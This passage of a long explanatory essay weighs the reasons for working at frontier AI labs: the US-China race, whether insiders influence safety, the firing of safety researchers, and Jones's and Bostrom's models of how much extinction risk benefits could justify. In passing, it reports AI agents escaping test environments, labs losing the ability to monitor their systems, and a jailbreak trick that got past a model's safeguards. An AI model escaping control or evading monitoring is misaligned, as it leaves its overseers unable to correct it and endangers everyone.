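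A shortage of chips also limits how fast China can go. Anthropic cites an analysis of plans by China's Huawei and America's Nvidia, which projects that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues that the controls may be speeding China up, because they push its engineers to do more with fewer chips. Anthropic replies that finding such efficiencies also takes a lot of computing power. The narrowing gap is compatible with both views, since it could come from clever engineering, smuggling or copying.

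### What China says about the danger

Xi Jinping, China's president, talks about loss of control more readily than Trump does. At the White House in September 2026, he said that both countries should ensure AI development is "always under human control", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). He repeated the point when he met Trump in Shenzhen in November. The leader of a one-party state has an obvious reason to fear AI that the party can't control. But the statement doesn't commit him to anything, and he may mean only that the party should control AI.

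Chinese labs offer less reassurance about safety. Anthropic acknowledges that more researchers at these labs now worry about it, but says that as of 2025 only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results. Anthropic isn't neutral, because it wants tighter restrictions on these labs, but others can easily check how many have published results.

Chinese state media rejected Amodei's September essay even though he called for a slowdown. The state-backed Global Times called his plan a "Cold War playbook" for curbing China's AI development, according to CoinGape's *China Slams Anthropic CEO’s AI Slowdown Plan as “Cold War Playbook”*. Cyprus Mail quotes Chinese state media as also accusing him of using Cold War tactics to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology".

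The Global Times's experts had a fair point, though the newspaper has its own reasons to attack American restrictions. In *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026), the Russian state outlet Sputnik's version of the Global Times report, the technology commentator Xiang Ligang says that Amodei contradicts himself. Amodei accepts that pacing AI worldwide needs China's cooperation, but also wants to slow China down and widen America's lead over it.

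The two aims aren't strictly contradictory. Anthropic thinks China will negotiate more seriously if it is far behind. But a government that is far behind also has a reason to refuse any agreement that would keep it there. *Against Aschenbrenner* makes a related criticism of *Situational Awareness*, arguing that describing AI as a national security contest helps create the dangerous world Aschenbrenner describes. Beijing's reaction to Amodei is some evidence for this, because Chinese state media treated a proposal for restraint as a plan for containment.

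### What the two governments have agreed

On 25 September 2026 the White House announced a dialogue with China on the risks and benefits of superintelligence (SI), and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. China's State Council confirmed both the next day. Its statement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), used almost the same words but said "AI" where the White House had written "SI".

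The announcement gave no starting date for the channel and did not specify which incidents would justify using it or what each side would disclose, according to InfoCom's Greek report *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other.

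The governments went a little further in November. Before the Shenzhen meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He added that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. Afterwards he said Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump also announced "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of them. The competition continued. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China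 objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

None of these agreements limits how powerful a model either country may build, so they don't refute the second premise. An incident channel could stop one government from mistaking a runaway AI system for a deliberate attack, but the system would already have escaped. The agreements matter more as evidence that both governments want to avoid some of the same AI dangers. They could build on that if they later tried to negotiate a limit.

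### A system that nobody controls

The China argument is mainly about which government will control advanced AI. Researchers who fear extinction are worried that no government will:

| | People can control it | Nobody can control it |
|---|---|---|
| The United States builds it first | American power | Disaster for everyone |
| China builds it first | Chinese power | Disaster for everyone |

Beating China to superintelligence helps democracies only if they can control it, because an uncontrolled superintelligence would be as deadly to Americans if it were built in the United States as if it were built in China.

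Defenders of the argument can reply that American labs are more likely to keep control of their models. Anthropic cites a US government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. But the test measures whether a model will help someone misuse it, and a model that refuses to help a terrorist could still pursue its own goals. The agents that escaped from test environments in the summer of 2026 belonged to American companies. Those companies also had the most capable models, so their record doesn't show that Chinese labs are safer.

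The third premise still matters because China winning the race could be terrible even if everyone survived. Anthropic argues that dictators have always depended on people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that AI could remove this limit. But American control wouldn't necessarily mean control by voters. In the essay that Axios quoted, Amodei named AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments.

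Whether the danger from China justifies racing depends on how bad Chinese control would be compared with extinction. Count everyone's death as a loss of 100 and an American-led world as a loss of zero. Suppose that racing gives the United States a 90% chance of finishing first but carries a 20% risk of extinction, and that going slower lowers those figures to 60% and 10%. In either case, the risk of extinction is the same whoever wins.

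| Loss from a Chinese-led world | Expected loss if the US races | Expected loss if it goes slower |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.8 | 13.6 |
| 50 | 24 | 28 |

With these invented figures, racing is the better choice only if a Chinese-led world would be more than about 36% as bad as everyone dying. Someone who expects a permanent, inescapable dictatorship might well think it would be that bad. But they have to make the comparison, and "whoever wins SI wins" leaves out extinction.

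### Has anyone spent a lead on safety?

The best reply to this objection is that a lead gives a country time to make AI safe. Aschenbrenner, who called controlling much smarter systems an unsolved problem, thought a country could give up part of a two-year lead to work on safety, but not part of a two-month lead. Anthropic likewise argues that in a close race, companies would release models with fewer precautions and governments would hesitate to regulate. It wants the United States to be 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028.

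A lead makes AI safer in this way only if the leader eventually gives some of it up. A country that is 12 months ahead can stop for 12 months, or work at half speed for 24, before a rival moving at a steady pace catches up. Amodei wants an extra year or two for alignment without giving up America's lead. That can work only if China slows down too, either by agreement or because tighter controls deprive it of chips and models to copy. He thinks such controls could widen the lead significantly over the next three to five years, but his first worry is that AI has been advancing drastically faster since the summer of 2026.

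American companies have used very little of their lead this way so far. When OpenAI announced Astra in September 2026, it admitted that it was increasingly unable to control or even monitor its AI systems, according to Cyprus Mail, but it didn't delay the release. Anthropic did delay training, but for only six weeks. Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because studying the alignment of such weak models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. That is a reasonable defence of the labs' early haste, but he calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", so it no longer applies.

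Several competing companies share America's lead over China. If OpenAI is eight months ahead of DeepSeek but only one month ahead of Anthropic, it can't pause for eight months without falling behind Anthropic. The United States would need an agreement or a law covering its own companies before it could use its lead for safety.

### A duty to stay

Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, said that AI companies have "a responsibility to put America's national security first". An employee who agrees may feel the same responsibility. Most other reasons for working at a lab make staying permissible, but this one can make staying feel like a duty and leaving feel like desertion. Physicists who joined the wartime bomb project because they feared a German bomb might have felt the same way about leaving. This sense of duty can also make colleagues who question the race seem disloyal.

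Coxon's remark to Mills about "excessive paranoia" over China suggests that some Anthropic staff feel this pressure, though he offered it only as a tentative impression. Even a reasonable fear of China can make people less willing to examine their response to it.

The duty to help democracies build it first conflicts with the claim that lab staff are easy to replace. If someone equally good would take a researcher's job, leaving it doesn't help China. A researcher whose departure would help China because they are hard to replace is also making a real difference to how fast dangerous AI arrives.

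Someone who accepts all four premises also doesn't have to make AI more powerful. Aschenbrenner warned that the labs' security was so poor that they were practically handing their secrets to China, and that American safety work would be mostly irrelevant if another country stole the models. A capabilities researcher could leave to protect AI models from theft, or to help the government catch chip smugglers, and still be defending America's lead.

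## Can one person do more good inside a lab than outside it?

An employee can make the world safer even if their company makes it more dangerous overall. Safety researchers at frontier labs rely on this possibility, and Carlsmith's essay about joining Anthropic is probably the fullest defence of it. He took the job even though he put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits and wrote that no company had an adequate plan.

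### Carlsmith's case for joining

Carlsmith thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, because a frontier lab can do things few other organisations can. It can study the most capable models and publish what it finds, show the public alarming behaviour, set an example for the industry, and lobby for regulation with unusual authority. He weighs this against the company's part in speeding up AI and intensifying the race. He feels worse when he imagines the industry without Anthropic, though he admits that a fair comparison would include what its staff would be doing instead.

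He is also wary of counting on Anthropic to do these things when they would badly damage its business. This is a serious limitation because the actions that would matter most in an emergency, such as abandoning a model while rivals carried on, would also damage the business most.

Carlsmith argues that even if Anthropic did more harm than good, that wouldn't settle whether he should work there. An employee normally strengthens whatever the company is already doing, so anyone who joins a harmful company should expect to do harm. But a particular job can be an exception. Suppose a company with 2,000 employees raises the risk of extinction by one percentage point, so that the average employee adds 0.0005 points. A safety researcher might add that much by helping the company succeed but remove 0.002 points through her research, lowering the risk by 0.0015 points overall.

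Nobody can measure either figure, so someone who wants the job can easily believe the second is larger. Carlsmith says people should correct for such biases. He mostly relies on a strong intuition that some safety researchers he knows, including Hubinger, are right to work where they do.

His own job was to help design Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic's AI model should behave. He takes seriously the objection that this is the wrong problem, since the hard part is getting an AI to obey a rule against killing everyone, not writing the rule. He replies that an AI could follow its instructions and still cause a disaster nobody had foreseen, as happened when King Midas got his wish. The document could also affect other dangers, such as people using AI to seize power. He thought his background suited the work, and said he would leave if joining proved to be a mistake.

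Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called a 10% chance of extinction "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. SMARTmania reports that he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risks. Because this condition depends on what he believes, he could go on meeting it even if his work achieved nothing. A stricter condition would name a result in advance, such as the company using his team's research within two years.

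Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that getting safety work implemented inside a frontier company is harder than working out what to do. Shah thinks catastrophic misalignment is plausible but unlikely, so his choice to work at a frontier lab needs less explanation than Nanda's.

### The objections he answers

Some critics think worried people should work outside the labs on capability restraint, which means deliberately slowing or halting the growth of AI capabilities, since the companies have strong reasons to resist it. Carlsmith supports restraint but doesn't want to rely on it alone, because a slowdown mainly provides time in which someone still has to learn how to make AI safe. He adds that a lab can also promote restraint by sharing evidence of danger or supporting regulation.

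A commenter on the essay objected that Carlsmith had ignored an obvious alternative, working for an international treaty as a lobbyist or diplomat. Carlsmith says much of his uncertainty is about whether he could do more valuable work elsewhere, but he declines to explain his thinking. The essay therefore makes a reasonable case that he could do good at Anthropic, but not that he could do more good there than anywhere else.

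He also responds to five worries about what joining does to a safety researcher or to the safety community:

- **Concentration of talent.** Anthropic already employs so many safety researchers that one company's mistakes or groupthink could affect much of the field. Carlsmith concedes that he is making this worse, but thinks his particular job is better done there.
- **Restricted speech.** He agreed with Anthropic that he would need approval only to publish about his work there. He can write freely about anything else if he makes clear that he speaks for himself.
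- **Shifted views.** He had published his main views before joining and plans to keep talking to people who disagree with Anthropic. He won't promise that his views will never move closer to his colleagues'.
- **Equity.** He intends to arrange his finances so that he can afford to leave, or to see the shares lose value.
- **Implied endorsement.** He lists his disagreements with the company, and says he is substantially more worried about misalignment than its typical employee.

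Working at Anthropic has limited people's speech less than critics might have expected. Hubinger and Marks both said publicly that AI could kill everyone, and neither had to resign to do so. But employees who can warn about AI in general may still not be free to disclose what the company is doing, and Carlsmith acknowledges that informal pressure can also restrain people.

Shifted views are harder to guard against, because people whose judgement has drifted will usually feel that they have learned something. City AM's *Should we be worried that AI's referees are leaving the pitch?* reports that Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote on leaving that he had often seen how hard it is for people to act on their values. Other people can at least compare Carlsmith's essay with what he says later.

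### When does staying give someone influence?

The economist Albert Hirschman wrote in *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970) that people in an organisation that is going wrong can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. Loyalty makes them more inclined to choose voice.

Hirschman noticed that exit can weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave. If a state school declines, for example, the most demanding parents may move their children to private schools, and the school loses the people most likely to make it improve.

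OpenAI's safety staff had a similar experience in 2024. The company had promised 20% of its computing power to its Superalignment team, which was set up to work out how to control superintelligence. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024, saying that it had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight people known for their safety concerns who had recently left, two of whom OpenAI had reportedly fired. OpenAI then shut the team down and moved its work into other groups. Ten people, not counting administrators and communications staff, had contributed to the team's December 2023 announcement of research grants, and only three of them still worked at OpenAI five months later.

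People left because they were losing influence, and those who remained then had fewer allies and even less influence. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that people focused on AGI safety were "being increasingly marginalized". Rosie Campbell, a policy researcher, left late that year after OpenAI dissolved its AGI Readiness team and Miles Brundage, who led it, departed. She wrote that she could pursue the goal of safe AGI more effectively from outside.

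Hirschman's theory also implies that managers pay more attention to people who might leave. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff got Sam Altman reinstated by threatening to quit together, but many of the safety researchers came to distrust him. According to Transformer, Leike and Kokotajlo appear not to have signed the staff letter. Three board members whom Fortune describes as focused on AGI safety lost their seats during the dispute.

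Schoppa's *Taking Voice Seriously* disputes the idea that people have power only if they can leave easily. People with few alternatives have more reason to organise. Being able to find other jobs easily may give AI researchers less influence than one might expect, because those in demand can leave one at a time instead of organising, as most of OpenAI's did.

Leaving a lab also doesn't take anyone out of danger. Customers who switch brands are no longer affected by the old product, but a lab's superintelligence could kill its former employees too. Hirschman contrasted immigrants, who lose interest in the place they left, with émigrés, who keep trying to change it from abroad. Leike and Coxon behaved like émigrés. Their example also shows that a person can combine exit and voice by resigning and speaking out at once.

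### Have insiders changed any decisions?

Employees have changed company policy on military work and on their own right to speak. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse footage from US military drones, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons.

But Google dropped the promise in 2025, and Alex Turner resigned from Google DeepMind the next year over a Pentagon contract that he said had no binding restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. In Shapira's *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%*, Turner said that the people best known inside Google for caring about AI ethics "largely didn't act".

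Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. In May 2024, after journalists published the terms, the company released most former employees from their promises not to criticise it. Carlsmith notes that Anthropic has also dropped its secret non-disparagement agreements and stopped enforcing the old ones.

In June 2024 eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published an open letter known as "A Right to Warn". They wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns about AI risks. They asked companies to let staff raise them anonymously with boards, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish people who went public when everything else had failed. Nanda signed under his own name, but all the current OpenAI employees signed anonymously. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the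 group called OpenAI reckless but offered few details. The complaint is fair, but people bound by the confidentiality agreements could not easily give them.

Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, says that pressure on the labs has a "pretty remarkable" record for the modest effort involved. He thinks it works partly because many people at the companies want to do the right thing, and partly because managers fear that staff will decide they work for "the bad guys". In a recent example he gives, Anthropic had been privately circulating a draft federal law under which only the Commerce Secretary could ask a court to halt the training of a dangerous model, and any order would expire after 45 days. After fierce criticism online, the company agreed to rewrite the part that overrode state laws. Wiblin thinks the promised changes still wouldn't let states stop a training run,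 and he urged Anthropic's staff to keep objecting.

Objecting can be risky. In October 2026 three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, announced that OpenAI had fired them. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact with METR while it investigated the attack on Hugging Face. In a statement reproduced in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026), he said he was told verbally that he was fired for how he communicated with METR. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

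OpenAI denied this in a reply reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It said that the three had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that it had never fired anyone for raising concerns. Wiblin thinks the company's first reasons looked like pretexts, because they differed from person to person even though all three meetings took place at the same time. He also cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the firings began with a leak investigation. Outsiders can't tell who is right. But even if OpenAI had good grounds for the firings, Wang's warning that her former colleagues may now be afraid to speak could be true, since they don't know exactly what they are allowed to say.

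Earlier that year OpenAI had fired another safety executive, Ryan Beiermeister, after she opposed a plan to allow pornographic content on ChatGPT (CNN, 2026). The company said she had discriminated against a male employee and that the firing was unrelated to any issue she had raised. She called the accusation "absolutely false".

None of these cases shows employees persuading a lab to stop training a model because it might kill everyone. But the public record probably understates insiders' influence, because a researcher who talks a manager out of a bad decision has no reason to announce it, while one who fails and resigns often explains why. Safety researchers may have won many arguments in private, but outsiders have no way to check.

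### How alignment research made chatbots saleable

Even a safety researcher whose employer listens to her may do harm if her work also makes AI more powerful. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Patel credits Paul Christiano with inventing it while leading alignment research at OpenAI.

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot to do a backflip. It is hard to write a formula that scores backflips, so they showed a person pairs of short video clips and asked which was better. A program learned to predict the person's choices, and the robot practised whatever that program scored highly. The training needed only about 900 choices. This was a step towards solving a real alignment problem, because people want many things that they can recognise but can't define.

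OpenAI later used the same method on language models, with people comparing written answers. After pretraining, a model can only continue text, so it may respond to a question with a list of similar questions. Human feedback taught models to answer. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. ChatGPT, trained with the same method, came out that November, and its success drew far more money and competition into the industry.

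The example shows that alignment researchers can't decide how a company will use their work. But the research didn't necessarily do more harm than good, since someone else might have found another way to make chatbots useful, and RLHF also helps to stop chatbots from assisting criminals.

Whether such research is worthwhile depends on how much sooner it brings superintelligence. If each extra year of preparation before superintelligence lowered the risk of extinction by two percentage points, a technique that brought superintelligence forward by three months would add half a point of risk. It would be worthwhile only if it also removed more than half a point.

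Nanda goes much further in defending this kind of work. *Neel Nanda on Leading a Google DeepMind Team at 26*, a set of notes on an interview, quotes him as saying that safety work that doesn't advance capabilities is "probably bad safety work". This makes some sense, since a method that makes a model do what people want will usually make it more useful. But it is too strong as a general rule, because protecting a model from thieves or testing whether it deceives its developers can be valuable without making the model more capable. Carlsmith is more cautious. He thinks parts of the safety community have been too careful to avoid speeding up capabilities, but he sees arguments on both sides.

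*Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* also argues that studying a model's dangerous abilities inside a lab can give colleagues ideas for building new ones, and that a company under competitive pressure can order safety staff to do different work. In July 2024, OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry, a senior safety leader, from the team that tracked catastrophic risks to work on AI reasoning, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the role within a year and became an intern on a healthcare team, apparently by choice.

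### How much can outsiders see?

People who favor working inside a lab usually argue that safety researchers need access to the most capable models. Outsiders can download some models and study them in full, but the leading labs don't offer their best ones for download. Most outside researchers can only send those models questions and read the answers. They can't inspect the models' internal workings or test versions that a lab hasn't released. Unreleased versions may be the most dangerous, especially if a lab is using them to build their successors.

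Joe Benton saw the same problem as a reason to leave. He quit Anthropic's safety team, where Hubinger had been his manager, to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he wrote that an AI company could lose control of its systems "without the public ever knowing". He thinks competition pushes every lab to underinvest in safety, and doubts that politicians will restrain the labs while nobody outside can see what they do. On this view, an insider can persuade managers to do only what competition allows, but an outsider may be able to change the conditions for every company.

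Benton's route became more attractive a month later, when Anthropic gave a METR team employee-like access. OpenAI said in October that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. METR's staff can therefore do some work that used to require a job at a lab, without having to help the lab compete. But only a few outsiders have this access, and they have it because companies agreed to it.

Outside evaluators also need people inside the labs who will talk to them. According to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the three fired researchers urged the company to keep its promise to let outside monitors in. In a statement The Indian Express reproduced, Korbak said he worried that OpenAI would use the firings as a pretext to pull back from METR. An evaluator can report that a safeguard doesn't work, but someone at the company has to fix it. If every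 safety researcher followed Benton, METR would have fewer contacts inside the labs.

Researchers can move between labs and outside organizations. According to Patel, Christiano left OpenAI, ran the non-profit Alignment Research Center and was head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute before joining OpenAI's board. Christiano thinks labs should pause further algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. His work outside the lab led to his board seat, where he can press for that more effectively than he could have as an employee.

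### What the career advisers say

80,000 Hours tells people to consider the particular job as well as the company. It warns that most roles at frontier labs probably speed up AI progress, but it has continued to list safety jobs at them. It reasons that such a job can do good even if the company treats safety as a secondary concern and the person in the job has little political power.

Critics say this gives the labs too much credit. In 2024, after safety staff left OpenAI and its non-disparagement agreements became public, some wanted 80,000 Hours to stop listing OpenAI jobs, or at least to warn applicants. 80,000 Hours kept the safety jobs and linked the listings to its article on working at AI companies. One critic had also complained that some jobs it listed under AI safety looked more like lobbying or engineering support.

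Wiblin also calls on staff to object loudly once they have taken the job, and sometimes to quit. Someone who joins a lab to influence it and then never objects is unlikely to have much effect on its decisions. A candidate could ask when the safety team last changed the company's plans, and whether the people who pushed for the change still work there.

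## Could the benefits be worth a chance of extinction?

Some lab staff think advanced AI could do so much good that building it is worth some risk of killing everyone. This reason would apply even to a company with no rivals.

Lab leaders promise large benefits. The mathematician Olle Häggström writes in *Full speed ahead!* that Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* centres on fitting a century of scientific progress into a decade. Amodei suggested that people might then live about twice as long.

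The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose earlier work persuaded many people to fear superintelligence, has given the argument its strongest form. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) points out that 170,000 people die every day, and that everyone now alive will die within decades unless medicine improves enormously. He compares building superintelligence to having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, rather than to playing Russian roulette. People at the labs know the argument. Clark (2026) summarised it in *Import AI 445*, an issue of his newsletter, though that doesn't show he agrees with it.

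### How much risk is wealth worth?

Stanford economist Charles Jones tried to calculate how much risk such benefits could justify. SIEPR's *What point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise* describes him watching developers such as Altman both praise the technology and warn about it.

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) depends on two facts about people's preferences. The first is how much they value being alive. Americans typically value a year of life at about $250,000, judging by what they will pay to avoid small risks of death, and they consume about $40,000 a year. So they value a year of life at about six times what they consume in a year.

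The other is how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as people get richer. Economists measure this with relative risk aversion. If it is 1 (logarithmic utility), each doubling of a person's consumption improves their life by the same amount. If it is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

This example uses Jones's assumptions, but the arithmetic isn't his. Suppose that AI will either kill everyone or make everyone ten times richer, and that a year of life today scores 6.

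- **With logarithmic utility**, a year of the richer life scores 6 + ln 10, or about 8.3. The gamble breaks even when the chance of extinction is ln 10 / (6 + ln 10), or about 28%.
- **With risk aversion of 2**, a year of life scores 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's. The richer life scores 6.9, so the gamble breaks even at 0.9/6.9, or about 13%.

The same method gives the highest acceptable chance of extinction for other levels of wealth:

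| Consumption rises to | Risk aversion of 1 | Risk aversion of 2 | Risk aversion of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 10% | 8% | 6% |
| 10 times | 28% | 13% | 8% |
| 100 times | 43% | 14% | 8% |
| No limit | 100% | 14% | 8% |

With risk aversion of 2, the limit barely moves after the first tenfold increase because more money then adds almost nothing to the value of a year of life. A year of life scores 6 today and can never score more than 7, however rich people become, so someone who takes the gamble risks losing 6 points to gain at most 1.

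The example favors AI because it assumes that people would get no richer without it. When Jones assumes the economy would grow by 2% a year without AI, the limit with risk aversion of 2 falls from 14% to 7%, even if AI brings infinite wealth immediately. If AI instead raises growth to 10% a year, the limit is about 5%.

With logarithmic utility, infinite wealth would justify any risk short of certain death. Jones finds this unappealing, and much of the economic literature assumes stronger risk aversion. But *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that a few people with exceptionally low risk aversion may make the decision for everyone. The prospect of more wealth can't explain why a rich executive would want to take the risk, since Jones's reasoning implies that rich people should be more cautious than poor people, who have more to gain from abundance.

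The results are also sensitive to small changes in the risk. In another version of the model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in each year of use. With logarithmic utility, the best choice is to use AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2%, the best choice is not to use AI at all. Jones says he made up both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

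### What longer lives would change

A cure for ageing is a much stronger reason to take the gamble than wealth is. People don't get ten times as much enjoyment from ten times as much money, but doubling their lifespan gives them twice as many years to enjoy. Extinction would take years of life from people, so the gain and the loss can both be counted in years of life.

In the example with risk aversion of 2, suppose that AI also doubles everyone's remaining life. If humanity survives, people then get two years worth 6.9 each in place of every year worth 6, and the highest acceptable risk rises from 13% to 57%. Jones gets lower figures because he gives later years less weight and allows for ordinary growth, but the effect is still large. When AI raises growth to 10%, his limit rises from 5% to 29% if AI also halves the death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

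Bostrom's simplest model considers only length of life. He assumes people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. At a young adult's death rate, people would live about 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence immediately would then give people more expected years of life than never launching it, as long as the chance of extinction is below about 97% (1 − 40/1,400).

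That figure depends on people caring as much about a year in the distant future as about next year. If they value each year 3% less than the one before it, a rate Bostrom uses in his later models, the same calculation gives a limit of 44%. If medicine adds only 20 years, the limit is 33% even without that discount. Bostrom also concedes that few people would bet their life on a coin flip to double their remaining years, and he adjusts for this later in the paper.

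Bostrom thinks the old and the sick should generally want an earlier launch, because they are less likely to survive a delay. Someone of 85 may not live through a ten-year delay that someone of 20 probably would. He adds that giving priority to the worst off would mean launching sooner, because poor and ill people have less to lose and less time to wait.

### Why not wait?

Even if building superintelligence now is better than never building it, developers might keep most of the benefit and avoid much of the danger by waiting, just as a patient who needs surgery may do better to have it next year with a better surgeon. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay until the risk stops falling, and that calculations like his apply after that.

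Carlsmith thinks the benefits probably don't justify the current risk, even for someone who cares only about their own survival and comfort. Such a person would likely do better if developers spent at least a few more years learning how to make superintelligence safe.

Bostrom models this choice too. If the risk falls by a fixed percentage each year, it is best to launch when it reaches (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*). Here *m*₀ is the yearly chance of dying before superintelligence (1/40), *m*₁ is the chance afterwards (1/1,400), and *r* is the rate at which the risk falls. The formula gives these waiting times:

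| Chance of extinction if launched now | Risk falls by 1% a year | Falls by 10% a year | Falls by 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | No wait | No wait | 1.6 years |
| 20% | No wait | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | No wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |

Someone who agrees with Hubinger that the risk is at least 10% could favour either an immediate launch or a delay, depending on how fast they think safety research would reduce that risk. If the research achieves almost nothing, waiting only means that more people die of old age, but if it works quickly, a short wait is enough to make a launch safer.

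But Bostrom's formula makes short delays look much deadlier than they are. It gives everyone a 1-in-40 chance of dying each year, which produces the right average remaining lifespan but spreads deaths evenly over all ages. About 200 million people would then die in the first year, compared with 62 million at his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day. With the lower death rate, and a risk that falls by a tenth each year, it is worth waiting until the risk reaches about 6%, rather than the 19% his formula gives. Someone who starts at 10% should then wait nearly five years instead of launching immediately. That supports Carlsmith's view, at least if safety research makes steady progress.

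Delay could do even less harm if weaker AI systems improved medicine in the meantime. Bostrom considers a case in which people become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years. Most people could then expect to survive a 50-year delay, so it might make sense to wait that long.

Bostrom does recommend a pause, but only once developers can build superintelligence. He would move quickly until then and stop for months or a few years before deploying it, because researchers could learn much more by studying the real system. But this assumes that the system is harmless until someone deploys it, and AI agents much weaker than superintelligence have already escaped from test environments. It also requires companies to stop when they are closest to benefiting from the system. Bostrom admits that competition leaves less room for a pause, since the leader is only a few months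 ahead.

He also lists ways in which a pause could go wrong. Work could move to less scrupulous developers or military projects, computers could keep improving during the pause and make progress explosive once it ended, or a temporary halt could become a permanent ban. These are good reasons to design a pause carefully, but they don't show that medical advances would justify risking extinction, because a company that could wait safely would still do better to wait.

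### People who don't exist yet

Extinction would also prevent future generations from being born. Bostrom deliberately leaves their interests out of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. In a preface to an online version, he says he had planned to analyse them too, and that the best timing overall depends on important factors he hasn't covered. Häggström finds this exasperating. Bostrom's earlier work did a great deal to make the interests of future people central to the study of extinction, and Häggström thinks Bostrom is responsible for what he chooses to publish first.

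In Jones's model, giving more weight to future people can lower or raise the acceptable risk of extinction. If AI brings only wealth, the acceptable risk falls as he gives more weight to the distant future, eventually to zero. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk can rise above 90%, because all later generations would live longer too.

That surprising result comes from comparing AI now with no AI ever. If waiting is also an option, caring about the distant future is a strong reason to wait, because a ten-year delay is short compared with thousands of years of longer lives. Bostrom himself showed in 2003 that even a very long delay could be best for humanity as a whole if it made extinction less likely.

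Some philosophers reply that nobody is harmed by never being born, so extinction is bad only for the people it kills. Voters and governments also give little weight to people who might live in a thousand years. But anyone who cares less about future generations simply because they are far off in time should also care less about the later centuries of their own life, which makes a 1,400-year life less attractive.

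Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce the risk is worthwhile in most of the cases he considers, even if future generations count for nothing. Americans' willingness to pay for safety implies that avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth about $100,000 to each person.

Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) finds that it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent, and for selfish developers to accept more. Better safety techniques might therefore lead those developers to launch sooner instead of making the launch safer.

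### Who agreed to the risk?

Even a good bet can be wrong to make with someone else's life. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver whose passenger is travelling with two close relatives. A drawbridge is rising ahead, and the driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The passenger would refuse, and AI developers haven't given the people they put at risk that choice.

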